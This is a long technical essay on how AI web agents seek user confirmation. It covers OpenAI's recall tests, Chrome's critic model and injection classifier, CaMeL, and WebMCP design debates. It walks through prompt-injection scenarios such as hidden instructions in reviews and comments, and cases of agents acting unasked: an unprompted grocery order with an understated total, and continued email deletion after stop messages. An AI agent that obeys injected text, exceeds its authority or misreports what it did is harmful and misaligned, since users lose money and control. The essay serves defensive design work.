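The medication reminder is hard to capture in a list of dangerous actions. Creating a reminder costs no money, affects nobody else and is easy to undo, so few developers would label it consequential. But one wrong detail can cause harm if the user doesn't notice it in time.

OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation, and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, it asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have, a measure called recall. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent. This is so close to the recall figure that OpenAI seems to have assumed users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about, which recall does not measure.

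The company has published similar figures for several later models. OpenAI (2025) reran the test in May 2025, when it moved Operator to its o3 model, and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers Operator's successor. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced a new version of the test in March 2026, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) report the same three categories.

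| Model | Date | Test | All or general actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | Old | 92% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | Old | 94% | 100% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Old | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | New | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | New | 94% | 100% | 98% |
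| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | New | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The two halves of the table aren't comparable, because the new test is different and its "general" category isn't an overall average. In July 2025 OpenAI listed the two Operator models at 90.8 and 92.1 per cent, slightly below its first reported figures, so the old test or its scoring had probably changed.

Within each test, recall on general actions has barely changed, although the models improved greatly in other ways. This may be because many of the remaining misses are cases where it is debatable whether the model should have asked for confirmation. OpenAI similarly calls ChatGPT agent's 91.0 per cent an underestimate because many of the recorded failures weren't real ones.

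Recall on payments is higher, but misses accumulate over many payments. If GPT-5.6 Sol missed 2 per cent of payments in everyday use, and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 payments would go through without a prompt would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The user would have wanted most of these unprompted payments anyway. OpenAI doesn't state how many tasks the new test contains, so the fall from 100 to 98 per cent may reflect only a few cases.

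These figures also don't measure how often a model asks for confirmation unnecessarily. A model that asked before every click would have perfect recall, but its users would soon stop using it or stop reading the prompts. OpenAI looks for unnecessary requests for confirmation in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where it classes them as a form of deception, but its results for computer use don't include how often they occur.

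### What a written policy adds

Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It now trains the model to follow both OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that an app's developer supplies as text. OpenAI can therefore correct the policy without retraining the model, and a developer can make it stricter or looser for a particular app. OpenAI mentioned that users might one day set their own policy, for example to make the agent ask more often in some areas, but it didn't offer this at launch.

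The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, shows how much this text matters. It doesn't repeat the recall test in its main alignment results. Instead, OpenAI measured how often models caused bad outcomes in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks were deliberately confusing, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. These are the rates of unauthorised transactions:

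| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy, which users get by default, cut Sol's rate by about four fifths. With it, Terra, a cheaper model from the previous generation, did almost as well as Astra. So a page of instructions helped the older models about as much as a new generation of training. The policy helped Astra less because its training had already taught it much of the same caution.

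The policy helped less with data leaks. Astra leaked data in 4.3 per cent of cases without the policy and 4.5 per cent with it, effectively no change, while Sol's rate fell from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent. A purchase usually has a recognisable last step at which the model can stop and ask, but an agent can disclose data in any field it fills in.

Sol asked before 98 per cent of financial transactions in July's recall test, but it made unauthorised ones at a rate of 7.4 per cent in the workplace tasks. Both results can be right because the recall test measures whether the model asks before a relevant action, while OpenAI built the workplace tasks so that the right action is hard to identify. The 7.4 per cent figure is a better guide to what happens when a site is confusing, though it isn't an estimate of everyday risk.

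### A second model that doesn't read the page

Training and instructions still leave the decision with a model that reads untrusted pages. Chrome's Gemini-based agent therefore has a separate check. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a second Gemini-based model that reviews each action after the main model proposes it and before the browser carries it out.

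The critic receives the user's goal and a summary of the proposed action, which Parker calls metadata, but none of the page's unfiltered content. An instruction hidden in a product review therefore can't reach it directly. The critic approves or rejects the action based on whether it serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, it gives the main model feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

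A critic that compared Fowler's request to find cheap eggs with the proposed order should have rejected the order, even without knowing about the delivery fee or the tip. It would also stop an agent that had read a malicious review and was about to send the user's address to a stranger.

Chrome for Developers recommends a similar critic to anyone who builds an agent for WebMCP. It says the critic should also check that the agent puts personal information into a tool's inputs only when the tool strictly needs it. In Huang's dress search, a critic could flag "pregnant: yes" as irrelevant to finding a red dress with short sleeves. This is an advantage over hints, none of which covers what a call discloses.

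The critic checks whether an action fits the user's request, not whether it is consequential. If the user has asked the agent to buy shoes, the critic should approve the purchase at any price the user hasn't ruled out. Something else must make the agent stop and show the user the total.

The critic's narrow view also leaves it with less context, as Parker acknowledges. Suppose the agent is about to click a button. If the summary includes the button's label, the site has written part of what the critic reads. If the summary omits the label, the critic can't distinguish "View size chart" from "Pay now". The main model could describe the button in its own words, but then the critic depends on a model that an attacker may already have misled.

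The same problem is easier to see in a tool call. When the user asks to see their final cart and the agent proposes to call "finalizeCart", the critic compares the request with the call and finds that they match. A second model helps most when it has different information from the first, or at least makes different mistakes. Here both models read the same ambiguous name and are likely to interpret it the same way.

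Chrome pairs the critic with a classifier that, unlike the critic, reads every page the agent sees. It checks for indirect prompt injection and blocks actions based on content it classifies as an attack. Google's existing scam detection, Safe Browsing, also runs and might have recognised a fake shop like the one Guardio built. Parker describes the classifier as a useful layer that can't flag everything.

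Google has published more detail about this design than about how well it works. Parker reports that automated systems generate malicious sites to attack the agent, and that engineers judge each change by the attacks' success rate, but gives no rates. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, an update for companies that use Chrome, states that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly" but also gives no figures. Google does offer up to $20,000 to researchers who break through the agent's security boundaries. The reasons for keeping the critic away from the page are good, but outsiders can't yet tell how often it catches a bad action or rejects a good one.

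### Fixed rules about sites, sign-ins and commands

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and text on a page cannot change that result. Chrome's agent must get the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, which Chrome identifies by checking a list. It must also ask before Chrome signs in to a site with a password from Google Password Manager, and the model never has direct access to the passwords. Another rule applies without prompting the user. Chrome lets the model open a web address it has made up only if that address is already known and public, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

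These rules work only where a dangerous action has a simple outward sign. None of them would have helped Fowler, who was buying from a grocery service rather than a bank and had already logged in. A rule that triggered when the agent typed a card number would also have failed, because Instacart had his card on file.

Chrome therefore uses models for the most important case, deciding when to involve the user. According to Parker, the agent "will try to pause" before it completes a purchase, sends a message or takes another consequential action, and then either asks for permission or leaves the last step to the user. Parker groups this check with Google's other safety classifiers, whose accuracy the company is still improving.

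Eight months later, Berschadski described the same feature more firmly, writing that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action, such as finalising a contract, submitting a financial transaction or sending a mass email. Chrome can enforce a pause once something has recognised the action as high-stakes. But Berschadski describes no new way of recognising such actions, so Parker's "try" is probably still more accurate.

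OpenAI's watch mode depends on where the agent is working, not on what action it takes. In Operator, it applied on certain sites, such as email services, and paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or moved to another page. In ChatGPT agent, it began when the agent was in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in bank account, and lasted for the rest of the task. Watch mode guarantees that the user's browser is showing the right page, but not that the user is paying attention to it. It would have applied to Yue's inbox but not to a grocery order, unless OpenAI had included grocery sites.

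When a developer bans a whole kind of task, the model has to apply the ban, so refusal rates can vary from one model to the next in a way that a list of blocked addresses wouldn't. OpenAI barred Operator from buying or selling stocks and trained it to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes decisions, which it did in 94 per cent of test cases. OpenAI later reported refusal rates on a test of high-stakes financial tasks of 92 per cent for the first Operator model, 98 per cent for the second and 89 per cent for ChatGPT agent, the newest of the three.

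Anthropic used a similar mixture when it began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025. Users granted the agent access to individual sites, and the agent requested confirmation before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked some categories of site, including financial services.

Employers can add their own rules. Berschadski describes controls in the business version of Chrome that apply an employee's limits to the employee's agent, so the agent can't export data that the employee isn't allowed to export. The browser can also block transfers of sensitive data to public AI services. These controls help with the problem InfoQ raised, that many sites rely on employees' good sense to uphold company rules. But someone has to write each rule in advance, and few people will do that for their own household shopping.

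### Magentic-UI's labels for irreversible actions

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an experimental system in which people work alongside web agents, combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. Its developers give every command the agent can use one of three labels, as *Magentic-UI* (2025) explains:

- **Always irreversible**, for example uploading a file. The system asks the user to approve or refuse.
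- **Never irreversible**, for example scrolling. The system carries out the command without asking.
- **Maybe irreversible**, for example clicking a button. The system passes the proposed action to a language model, which decides whether the user needs to approve it.

These labels resemble MCP's hints, but the agent's own developer writes them, so a site can't change them. For example, a dishonest shop that wants the user's files can't label uploading as harmless.

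The last group is the weak point, because nearly everything a person would want to approve on a website, including placing an order, sending a message and deleting an account, happens through a click. Opening a menu and choosing a colour are also clicks. The labels reliably handle scrolling and uploads, but a model has to decide which clicks matter, and it can misjudge a vaguely worded button just as the agent can.

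WebMCP tools would presumably make that group larger. An agent's developers know what "scroll" does because they wrote the command, but they have never seen most of the tools that shops will offer. Under this scheme, every unfamiliar tool would start as "maybe irreversible", and the judge would have little information about it beyond the name and description the shop gave it.

### Deciding what the task permits in advance

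The last method is to decide what the agent may do before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Chrome applies this to origins, which are roughly individual websites. When a user starts a task, a "gating function" determines which origins the task needs. Like the critic, this function isn't exposed to untrusted pages. The full design has one set of origins that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type.

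Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a shopping cart on another site. The agent could read both sites but operate only the shop. If an attacker hid an instruction to transfer money in the recipe's comments, the agent couldn't act on it, because the user's bank is in neither set. The model also never sees embedded content, such as advertisements, from origins outside the sets. Before the agent can visit a new origin, a variant of the critic has to approve it.

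Google began with a simpler version that tracks only the origins where the agent may act, and planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected real tasks. People seldom know at the start which sites a task will need, so it is hard to choose a set of origins narrow enough to protect the user without causing constant interruptions.

Permissions granted by origin are also coarse, because the permission an agent needs to fill a cart on a shop's site also lets it check out. Separating the two requires permissions for particular actions. CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind that partly inspired Chrome's critic, works at that level.

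Take the earlier request to buy the shoes in the cart if they cost less than 90 euros. In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and the available tools, and turns the request into a short program. In simplified form, with an invented "viewCart" tool, the program might be:

```python
cart = viewCart()
total = extract_number(cart, "total in euros")
if total < 90:
    finalizeCart(cart.id, total)
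```

A second model does the extraction in the second line. It reads the contents of the cart, which may include hostile text, but it can't call any tools and can only return a number. Ordinary code runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Developers can also attach a policy to a tool. For example, a policy could let finalizeCart run only after the user has approved any total that came from a web page.

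Suppose the seller's product text contains a hidden instruction to buy a gift card as well. An ordinary agent might follow it, but CaMeL's program has no step for buying a gift card, and nothing the second model reads can add one. This protection is stronger than using a classifier or training a model to be cautious, because it doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack.

The text could still affect the number. If it led the second model to return 84.50 when the real total was 184.50, the program would go on to checkout. Only the policy requiring the user's approval, or a shop server that rejects a mismatched total, would then prevent the purchase.

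In its designers' tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks that can include injection attacks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That loss is modest for a guarantee of this kind. Some of it is hard to avoid, because a program written in advance can't handle a request such as "do whatever my landlord's email asks", where the user wants the agent to take instructions from what it reads.

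WebMCP would weaken the guarantee in one respect, because the first model has to know which tools exist before it can write the program, and on the open web the page supplies their names and descriptions. The shop can therefore put its own text in front of the one model the design is supposed to protect. A client could rely on a fixed set of tools from known providers, but it would lose the main attraction of WebMCP, that an agent can use a shop's tools on its first visit.

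### Effects that happen on the server

The four methods differ most when the agent's next action plainly goes beyond the request. They become more alike as the information about the action gets worse. The table compares them on Fowler's order, an ambiguous tool and a tool with a hidden effect.

| | Model that asks first | Second model | Fixed rules | Permissions set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
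| The user asks for the cheapest eggs, and the agent is about to order them | Should ask, though Operator didn't | Should reject the order | Allow it, as the card is already on file | Block it if the plan contains no order |
| The user asks to see the cart, and the agent calls a vaguely described finalizeCart that buys it | May not ask | Probably approves | Allow it | Allow it if the plan includes finalizeCart |
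| The user asks whether a jacket is in stock, and the shop's stock-checking tool also places a paid reservation | Has no reason to ask | Approves | Allow it | Allow it |

In the jacket example, the agent calls a tool named "checkStock" with an item number and a size. The call is what the user wanted, and it contains no price, personal details or new site. The shop's server reports that the jacket is available, but it also charges a ten-euro reservation fee to the saved card. Nothing available to the client before the call distinguishes this tool from one that only checks stock, so a more capable model wouldn't help. The same thing could happen if the agent clicked a button labelled "Check availability".

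A client can avoid being misled by a false label only by distrusting the tool from the start. Even the careful guidance from Chrome for Developers doesn't go that far. It advises agents to assume that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or read-only hint clearly states otherwise. This default is sensible for an unlabelled tool, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest shop that adds a false label.

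An action can have a hidden effect even when the site is honest. For example, a hotel may release a guest's old booking as soon as the agent asks to change the dates. The people who run the hotel's site know this, but the makers of a general-purpose agent usually don't.

*Building the Web for Agents* (2025) concludes that sites should have a central part in setting approval rules. It argues that a banking application needs different approvals from a news article, and that agent makers shouldn't have to infer such requirements from outside. Sites do know more about what their own actions require. If honest sites described their actions properly, some of the mistakes in this section would disappear, including the misreading of finalizeCart. The proposal offers much less protection against a site that profits when the user isn't asked for approval.

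A client can avoid that risk and keep much of the benefit by letting a site add prompts but never remove them. It would ask the user whenever its own checks or consequentialHint gave it a reason to. The honest hotel could then warn that changing the dates releases the old booking, which no model could have guessed from the page. This would not stop the shop with the paid reservation from taking ten euros.

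## The confirmation step and who controls it

Operator bought Fowler's eggs without asking him. A confirmation prompt might not have helped much, because the agent later understated the total and could have put the same wrong figure in its question. Even a well-timed confirmation step can fail, depending on who writes the question, who displays it and what happens to the answer.

### The parts of a confirmation step

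A rule in the client, a model's judgement, the site's own code or a hint can trigger the confirmation step. The WebMCP group decided on 28 May 2026 that consequentialHint should be false by default. W3C's minutes record an estimate that about 90 per cent of tools don't need it, and Hofmann warned against making users approve every tool every time.

The prompt can then appear in the page, in the browser's own interface, or in the agent's chat.

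| | In the page | In the browser | In the agent's chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | The site's code | A browser rule, a model or a hint | A model, or a rule in the client |
| Who writes the text | The site | The browser, from the call's inputs | The language model, or the client's code |
| What the user can inspect | Whatever the site shows, often the whole order | The site's address and the inputs | A summary, sometimes with the inputs |
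| Where the answer goes | To the site's code | To the browser, which holds the call | To the client's code, or into the conversation as text |
| Whom the user must trust | The site | The browser's maker and the site | The client's maker, the site, and the model if it writes the summary |

The site appears in every column because its server carries out the order. Wherever the confirmation prompt is shown, a shop can still charge 94.50 euros after the user has approved 84.50.

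The chat column covers two different designs that can look identical on a phone. In one, the client's code holds the call, displays its inputs and shows two buttons. If the user presses "No", the call never runs. In the other, the model writes a question and reads the reply. The user's "no" is then just more text in the context, like the messages in which Yue told her agent to stop deleting her email.

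A page can show the user the most detail, such as the items, delivery fee and returns policy for a shop order. A browser has less information about the order, but it can determine with certainty which site the agent is on and what is about to be sent. WebMCP's early design left the confirmation prompt to the page.

### One call with requestUserInteraction

Brosset (2026), in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps*, lists the requestUserInteraction method among the additions to the draft since August 2025. He describes it as a way for a tool to ask the browser to get the user's confirmation, but the page actually handled most of the confirmation process.

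MCPcat's *Build a WebMCP confirmation flow with requestUserInteraction* explains the mechanics. When an agent calls a tool, the browser gives the tool's function the agent's inputs and an object that represents the agent. That object has a single method, requestUserInteraction. In the finalizeCart tool, the function could use it like this:

```js
async execute({ cartId, total }, client) {
  const approved = await client.requestUserInteraction(async () => {
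    return await shop.showOrderDialog(cartId, total);
  });
  if (!approved) return "Customer declined. No order placed.";
  return await shop.placeOrder(cartId, total);
}
```

A call would go as follows:

1. The agent calls finalizeCart with a total of 84.50, and the browser starts the function.
2. The function calls requestUserInteraction and hands it a second function, which opens the shop's own dialog.
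3. The tool pauses, and the agent waits for it.
4. The user clicks, and the answer goes back to the shop's code, which places the order or stops.
5. The agent receives whatever text the shop's code returns.

Walderman gave a similar example at the group's meeting on 14 May, according to W3C's minutes. While a tool is ordering a product, the site shows the user a checkout form. The agent gets only the final result and doesn't need to know that the site asked the user anything.

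An honest shop can use this dialog to show the items and the delivery fee, which aren't among the tool's two inputs. The dialog also lets the user catch the mix-up in Huang's original example, because a user who only wanted to review the cart would see a request to pay before the shop charged the card. It works with every client, including one that never asks for confirmation itself.

The dialog is part of the page, so an agent that can click on the page could presumably click "Pay" in the dialog. A browser could block the agent's clicks while the dialog is open, but the draft contained no such rule. The section for the method's steps had only a note to fill them in later.

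### Why the dialog proves nothing about a dishonest site

A dishonest shop could leave the dialog out, display one total and charge another, or place the order after the user clicks "No". In each case its code could return "The customer approved this order", and the agent would have no record of its own to check this against, because the click went to the shop.

Client developers have started to plan for this. The documentation of agent-browser, a program agents use to operate browsers, tells developers not to accept a page's claims that the user has consented, and to apply the confirmation policy of the program hosting the agent to consequential operations. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), the notice announcing Chrome's trial of WebMCP, says that agents are expected to make sure sensitive information reaches sites only with the consent of the user supervising them. Chrome for Developers'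 advice to agent developers lists user confirmation among the deterministic guardrails, which don't rely on a model's judgement.

A page's dialog can add to the client's own confirmation step but can't replace it. If a client skips its prompt because the tool reports that the user has already agreed, it lets the site decide whether the action goes ahead.

### Objections to the method

Members of the WebMCP group had other complaints about requestUserInteraction. Huang objected that it forces a particular prompt on users who may already have decided. This is a fair objection when the user gave the details early, as with the book for at most twelve euros, but a weaker one for Jen's flyers, which had no price until the checkout page opened.

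W3C's minutes record VanderSloot's concern that an abusive site could be "hammering away" at the user with requests. He also wanted the method to guarantee that the user would always see the interaction. These aims conflict, because a guarantee that helps an honest shop reach its customer also gives an abusive site a reliable way to interrupt the user. Walderman passed on a related concern from Khushal Sagar, one of the engineers running Chrome's trial, that a malicious page could exploit the method by demanding attention too often. A more structured request might help, because the browser could then limit it.

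An objection about users who aren't at the browser changed the design. Alex Nahas, another participant, asked what should happen when a person directs the agent from a separate program such as Claude Desktop. Cloudflare, for instance, has experimental WebMCP support in a service that runs Chrome on its own servers without a visible window, so nobody would be looking at the screen if a shop opened a dialog. Cloudflare's service handles this with an embedded view in which the user can step in, but Nahas wanted a way to handle it in code.

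Walderman replied that requestUserInteraction would have to include more information so that the agent's program could determine what to show the user. The group agreed to work out a concrete design.

### Two pull requests

Walderman posted the design on 9 June under his GitHub name, bwalderman, as pull request 204, a proposed change to the draft. The pull request, *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput* (bwalderman, 2026), proposed a new method with three modes.

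| Mode | What happens | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| interactive | The page runs its own dialog, as before | At the user's own browser |
| form | The site sends a list of fields, and the agent's program draws the form | At the browser or remotely |
| url | The user opens a separate web address, for example to log in or pay | At the browser or remotely |

The group discussed the modes on 11 June. Farolino had originally leaned towards the form mode because it keeps the interaction in the browser, but according to W3C's minutes he had become more sceptical. Tools would have to account for whether their user was local or remote, which would complicate them. He argued that MCP servers need something like the form mode because, unlike web pages, they have no HTML forms. He also pointed out that a tool can already open another page without a special mode.

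Walderman accepted much of this about forms, having heard similar criticism from others, but defended the url mode. If the browser runs on a server and the user is in a chat app on a phone, the user won't see a new tab that the page opens. With the url mode, the browser could forward the address to the phone. Farolino answered that the browser doesn't always detect that an agent is driving it, so it may be unable to determine where to forward the address. But he saw value in sending the user somewhere outside the agent's environment.

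The group agreed to specify the interactive mode first and keep discussing the others. The interactive mode is the easiest to build and the one the Chrome team wanted. It also gives the page full control of the prompt. The form mode would have let the user's software display the question, although the site would still have supplied the fields.

Meanwhile, Farolino had objected that pull request 204 would put empty stubs in the draft, since it outlined the new method but left its steps for later. François Beaufort, who helps write Chrome's WebMCP documentation, asked whether to remove the old interface too until the group had a proper replacement. Farolino agreed and opened pull request 205, which deletes requestUserInteraction and the object that carried it. A tool's function would then receive only the agent's inputs.

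Both pull requests were still open in mid-June, and W3C's minutes of 20 August record no further decision about user interaction. Only the replacement's interactive mode had therefore been accepted, and it was still a plan.

Chrome's documentation still points to the original. The security guidance from Chrome for Developers, last updated on 1 September, says the draft includes requestUserInteraction(), and its overview, updated on 7 October, suggests that sites include a command to request user interaction before a purchase. The sentence in the security guidance is probably a leftover, since that page first appeared on the same day as pull request 204. In *WebMCP: A Practical Guide to Agent-Ready Websites* (2026), a September tutorial that follows Chrome's current behaviour, every tool function takes only the agent's inputs. This is consistent with the removal but doesn't prove it, because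 a JavaScript function can ignore an extra argument.

Developers should probably not rely on the old method. If a browser no longer supplies the client object, the finalizeCart code above safely stops with an error before placing the order. If the function were written to ask the user only when the object is available, the checkout would charge the card without asking in that browser.

The removal affects an honest shop less than it seems to, because a tool's function can still open an ordinary dialog and wait for the click before placing the order, without special support from WebMCP. The shop does lose a standard way to signal to the browser that a tool needs a person to respond, which matters most when the tab is in the background or the user is away.

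### How an MCP server asks the user

An MCP server uses elicitation to ask the user a question, because it has no page on which to show a dialog. The server sends the question to the client, which displays it and returns the user's answer. Walderman took his form and url modes from elicitation.

Agent Client Protocol, a standard for communication between agents and the programs people use to access them, has adopted the same two modes from MCP's revision of 28 July 2026. Its rules for clients are stricter than anything in the WebMCP draft. The client must identify the agent that is asking and offer clear controls for declining and cancelling. In form mode, the user must be able to review and change the answers before the client sends them. In URL mode, the client must show the URL's host, such as the bank's domain, and get the user's consent before opening the URL.

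Form mode is only for data that isn't sensitive. Nahas and Walderman explained at the June meeting that what the user types in a form can go to the tool without entering the language model's context, but the program that runs the agent can still read it. A password should go through URL mode, where the user types it on a separate page that the agent's program can't read.

With elicitation, the client draws the form, so the user's side has its own record of the question and the answer, which a page-run dialog doesn't provide. A server can't turn a "no" into a "yes" without contradicting that record. But the server still decides what to ask and what to do next. For example, it could ask the user to approve a charge of 84.50 euros and then charge 94.50.

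*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) calls the July revision the protocol's biggest update since its launch. The revision also changed how a tool pauses. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* describes the new sequence. The client calls the tool, which runs until it needs something only a person can supply. The tool then returns a result marked "input_required" with its questions attached. The client collects the answers and sends the original call again with them included.

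The user approves during one call and the server acts during another. If the tool reserved the shoes before asking, it may reserve a second pair when the call comes back. If the reply to the second call gets lost and the client retries, the shop may receive two orders for one approval. TinyFish cites guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, so the server's developers have to prevent duplicates themselves. They can give each pending order a number and accept that number only once.

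### Forms that the agent fills in and the user submits

A simpler arrangement is to let the agent prepare everything and leave the last click to the user. WebMCP supports this through HTML forms that sites offer as tools. By default, the browser fills in the visible form and the user decides whether to submit it. The agent's call can submit the form only if the form has the toolautosubmit attribute.

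The user then sees every field in its usual place and can correct one, which a yes-or-no prompt doesn't allow. For the medication reminder that Operator set for the wrong date, the date would have appeared in its own box. The user still has to read it, and a neatly completed form doesn't encourage careful reading.

The demonstration shop in the September tutorial applies the same idea to checkout. It offers tools to search, fill the cart and open the checkout page, but none to place an order. According to the tutorial, the agent can't reach the "Place order" button, but this is true only if the agent can't click on the page.

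The user again depends on the site, because the site decides whether to add `toolautosubmit` and its code processes the form. Lumar, a company that checks whether websites are ready for agents, says on its *WebMCP* page that the W3C draft no longer specifies form-based tools, so developers have to rely on Chrome's documentation.

### Watching and taking over

A client can leave the last click to the user even when the site offers no support for this. In a takeover, the agent stops and the user operates the page, as with Operator's logins and some of the purchases that Parker describes in Chrome. The user sees the real checkout page instead of a summary, so the agent can't misreport the price.

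But the handover has to happen at the right time and on the right page. Operator had no reason to hand over control to Fowler because his card was saved, and in Guardio's phishing test the user took part on a page that the agent should never have opened. A client can reduce the risk of a handover on the wrong page by showing the site's address prominently whenever it hands over control.

When the user hands control back, the agent should read the page again before it continues, because the user may have changed the delivery address or removed an item. Any approval the user gave before taking over should lapse if it covered something that has since changed.

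Watching an agent requires less of the user at each step than approving each action, but the user's agreement is also less explicit, because the agent keeps acting unless the user steps in. Even in OpenAI's watch mode, a user who stays on the page and does nothing has in effect approved whatever the agent does.

Watching the agent can work when it clicks slowly through a checkout, because the user sees the order take shape. It works less well when the agent uses tools. In the tutorial's shop, the agent calls a tool and the cart on the screen changes from 0 items to 1. With a tool that places orders, the first visible sign could be the confirmation page, so the user would mostly learn what the agent had already done.

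A user watching the agent also needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the model. Yue had no such control on her phone. A stop button should make the client refuse all further calls, whatever the model generates next, but it can't recall a request that has already reached the shop.

### What a sound prompt needs

For actions that matter, the client should hold the call and ask the user itself. It should build the prompt from the call's actual parameters, not from a description of them, and show it in a display that the page can't alter. If the details change before the action runs, the approval should become void. Text in a prompt that comes from untrusted content can mislead the user.

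Suppose the agent has called finalizeCart with the cart number "c-4471" and a total of 84.50. Under the requirement about parameters, the prompt has to show 84.50, the value in the call, and it takes the shop's address from the browser. A summary written by the model could contain the wrong price, as Operator's did. If the model misread the page and put 48.50 in the call, the prompt would also show 48.50, but an honest shop's server would reject the order because the total didn't match the cart.

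Accurate parameters are useful only if the user can understand them. The cart number "c-4471" is an actual parameter, but it doesn't tell the user whether the cart holds one pair of shoes or a pair and a gift card. The shop could add the items, quantities and delivery address to the tool's inputs, so that the client could show them all and the server could check them against the cart. A client using the original version of the tool should at least tell the user that the call doesn't list the items, and it could offer to open the cart.

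Either the browser or the agent's program has to draw the prompt, in its own interface or window. The user's answer goes to the code that has paused the call. Neither the page nor the model should be able to press the button, which rules out any design where the agent can click its own confirmation prompt.

To meet the last requirement, the client records the site, the tool's definition and the exact inputs when the user approves, and compares them with the call immediately before running it. If anything differs, the client prompts the user again. It records the definition because a page can register tools at any time, and could replace finalizeCart while the prompt is open. The approval should cover one order and expire after a short time, so that a retry doesn't buy a second pair of shoes.

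| What happens after the user approves 84.50 euros | What the client should do |
|---|---|
| The agent changes the total to 94.50 | Cancel the approval and ask again |
| The page replaces the finalizeCart tool | Cancel the approval and ask again |
| The connection fails, and the agent calls the tool again | Check for an existing order before asking again |
| The shop's server charges 94.50 for an unchanged call | Nothing, as the client can't detect it in time |

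No prompt can cover the case in the last row. The client can ensure that it sends what the user approved, but not that the shop charges that amount, which is one reason payment systems use signed approvals.

Strict matching also causes unnecessary prompts at honest shops. If a delivery fee rises by 20 cents while the user is reading, the approval lapses and a second prompt appears for a trivial difference. The user in this example wanted the shoes if they cost less than 90 euros, so the client could ask for approval of this cart at any total below 90 euros. It would then accept the 20-cent increase but still stop the call if the total rose to 94.50. The shop's server would need to receive the same limit, and the items, seller and delivery address would still have to match exactly.

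## How people respond to confirmation requests

A confirmation request does not protect a user who clicks "approve" without reading, even if the client holds the agent's order, shows the exact total and seller, and relays the click accurately. Authorisation requires informed agreement, and a click alone is weak evidence of it. Most of the data on how weak this evidence is comes from coding agents, whose users may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

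### What a high approval rate can show

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent and argues that many users are probably clicking by reflex.

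The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether users read the prompts. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A user who reads every prompt and never errs rejects those five and approves the other 995, or 99.5 per cent. A user who approves everything without reading has a rate only half a percentage point higher, but allows all five dangerous requests.

Dangerous requests seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents that other developers had built on the company's models. About 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A language model made these judgements. Nearly half of the actions were programming work, so the share could be quite different for an agent that mostly shops.

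Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users are evidently willing to say no, but they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. The gap therefore doesn't show that they overlook dangers in individual commands.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any code written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

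*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so the user couldn't tell from the prompt what they were approving.

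Time pressure can also lead people to approve requests without much thought. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often did this because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something", so their approvals reflect time pressure more than trust in the agent.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

To measure how many dangerous actions people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text was different.

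Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic was evaluating, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

The testers also got worse as the prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly. But habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts from other software, not understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting.

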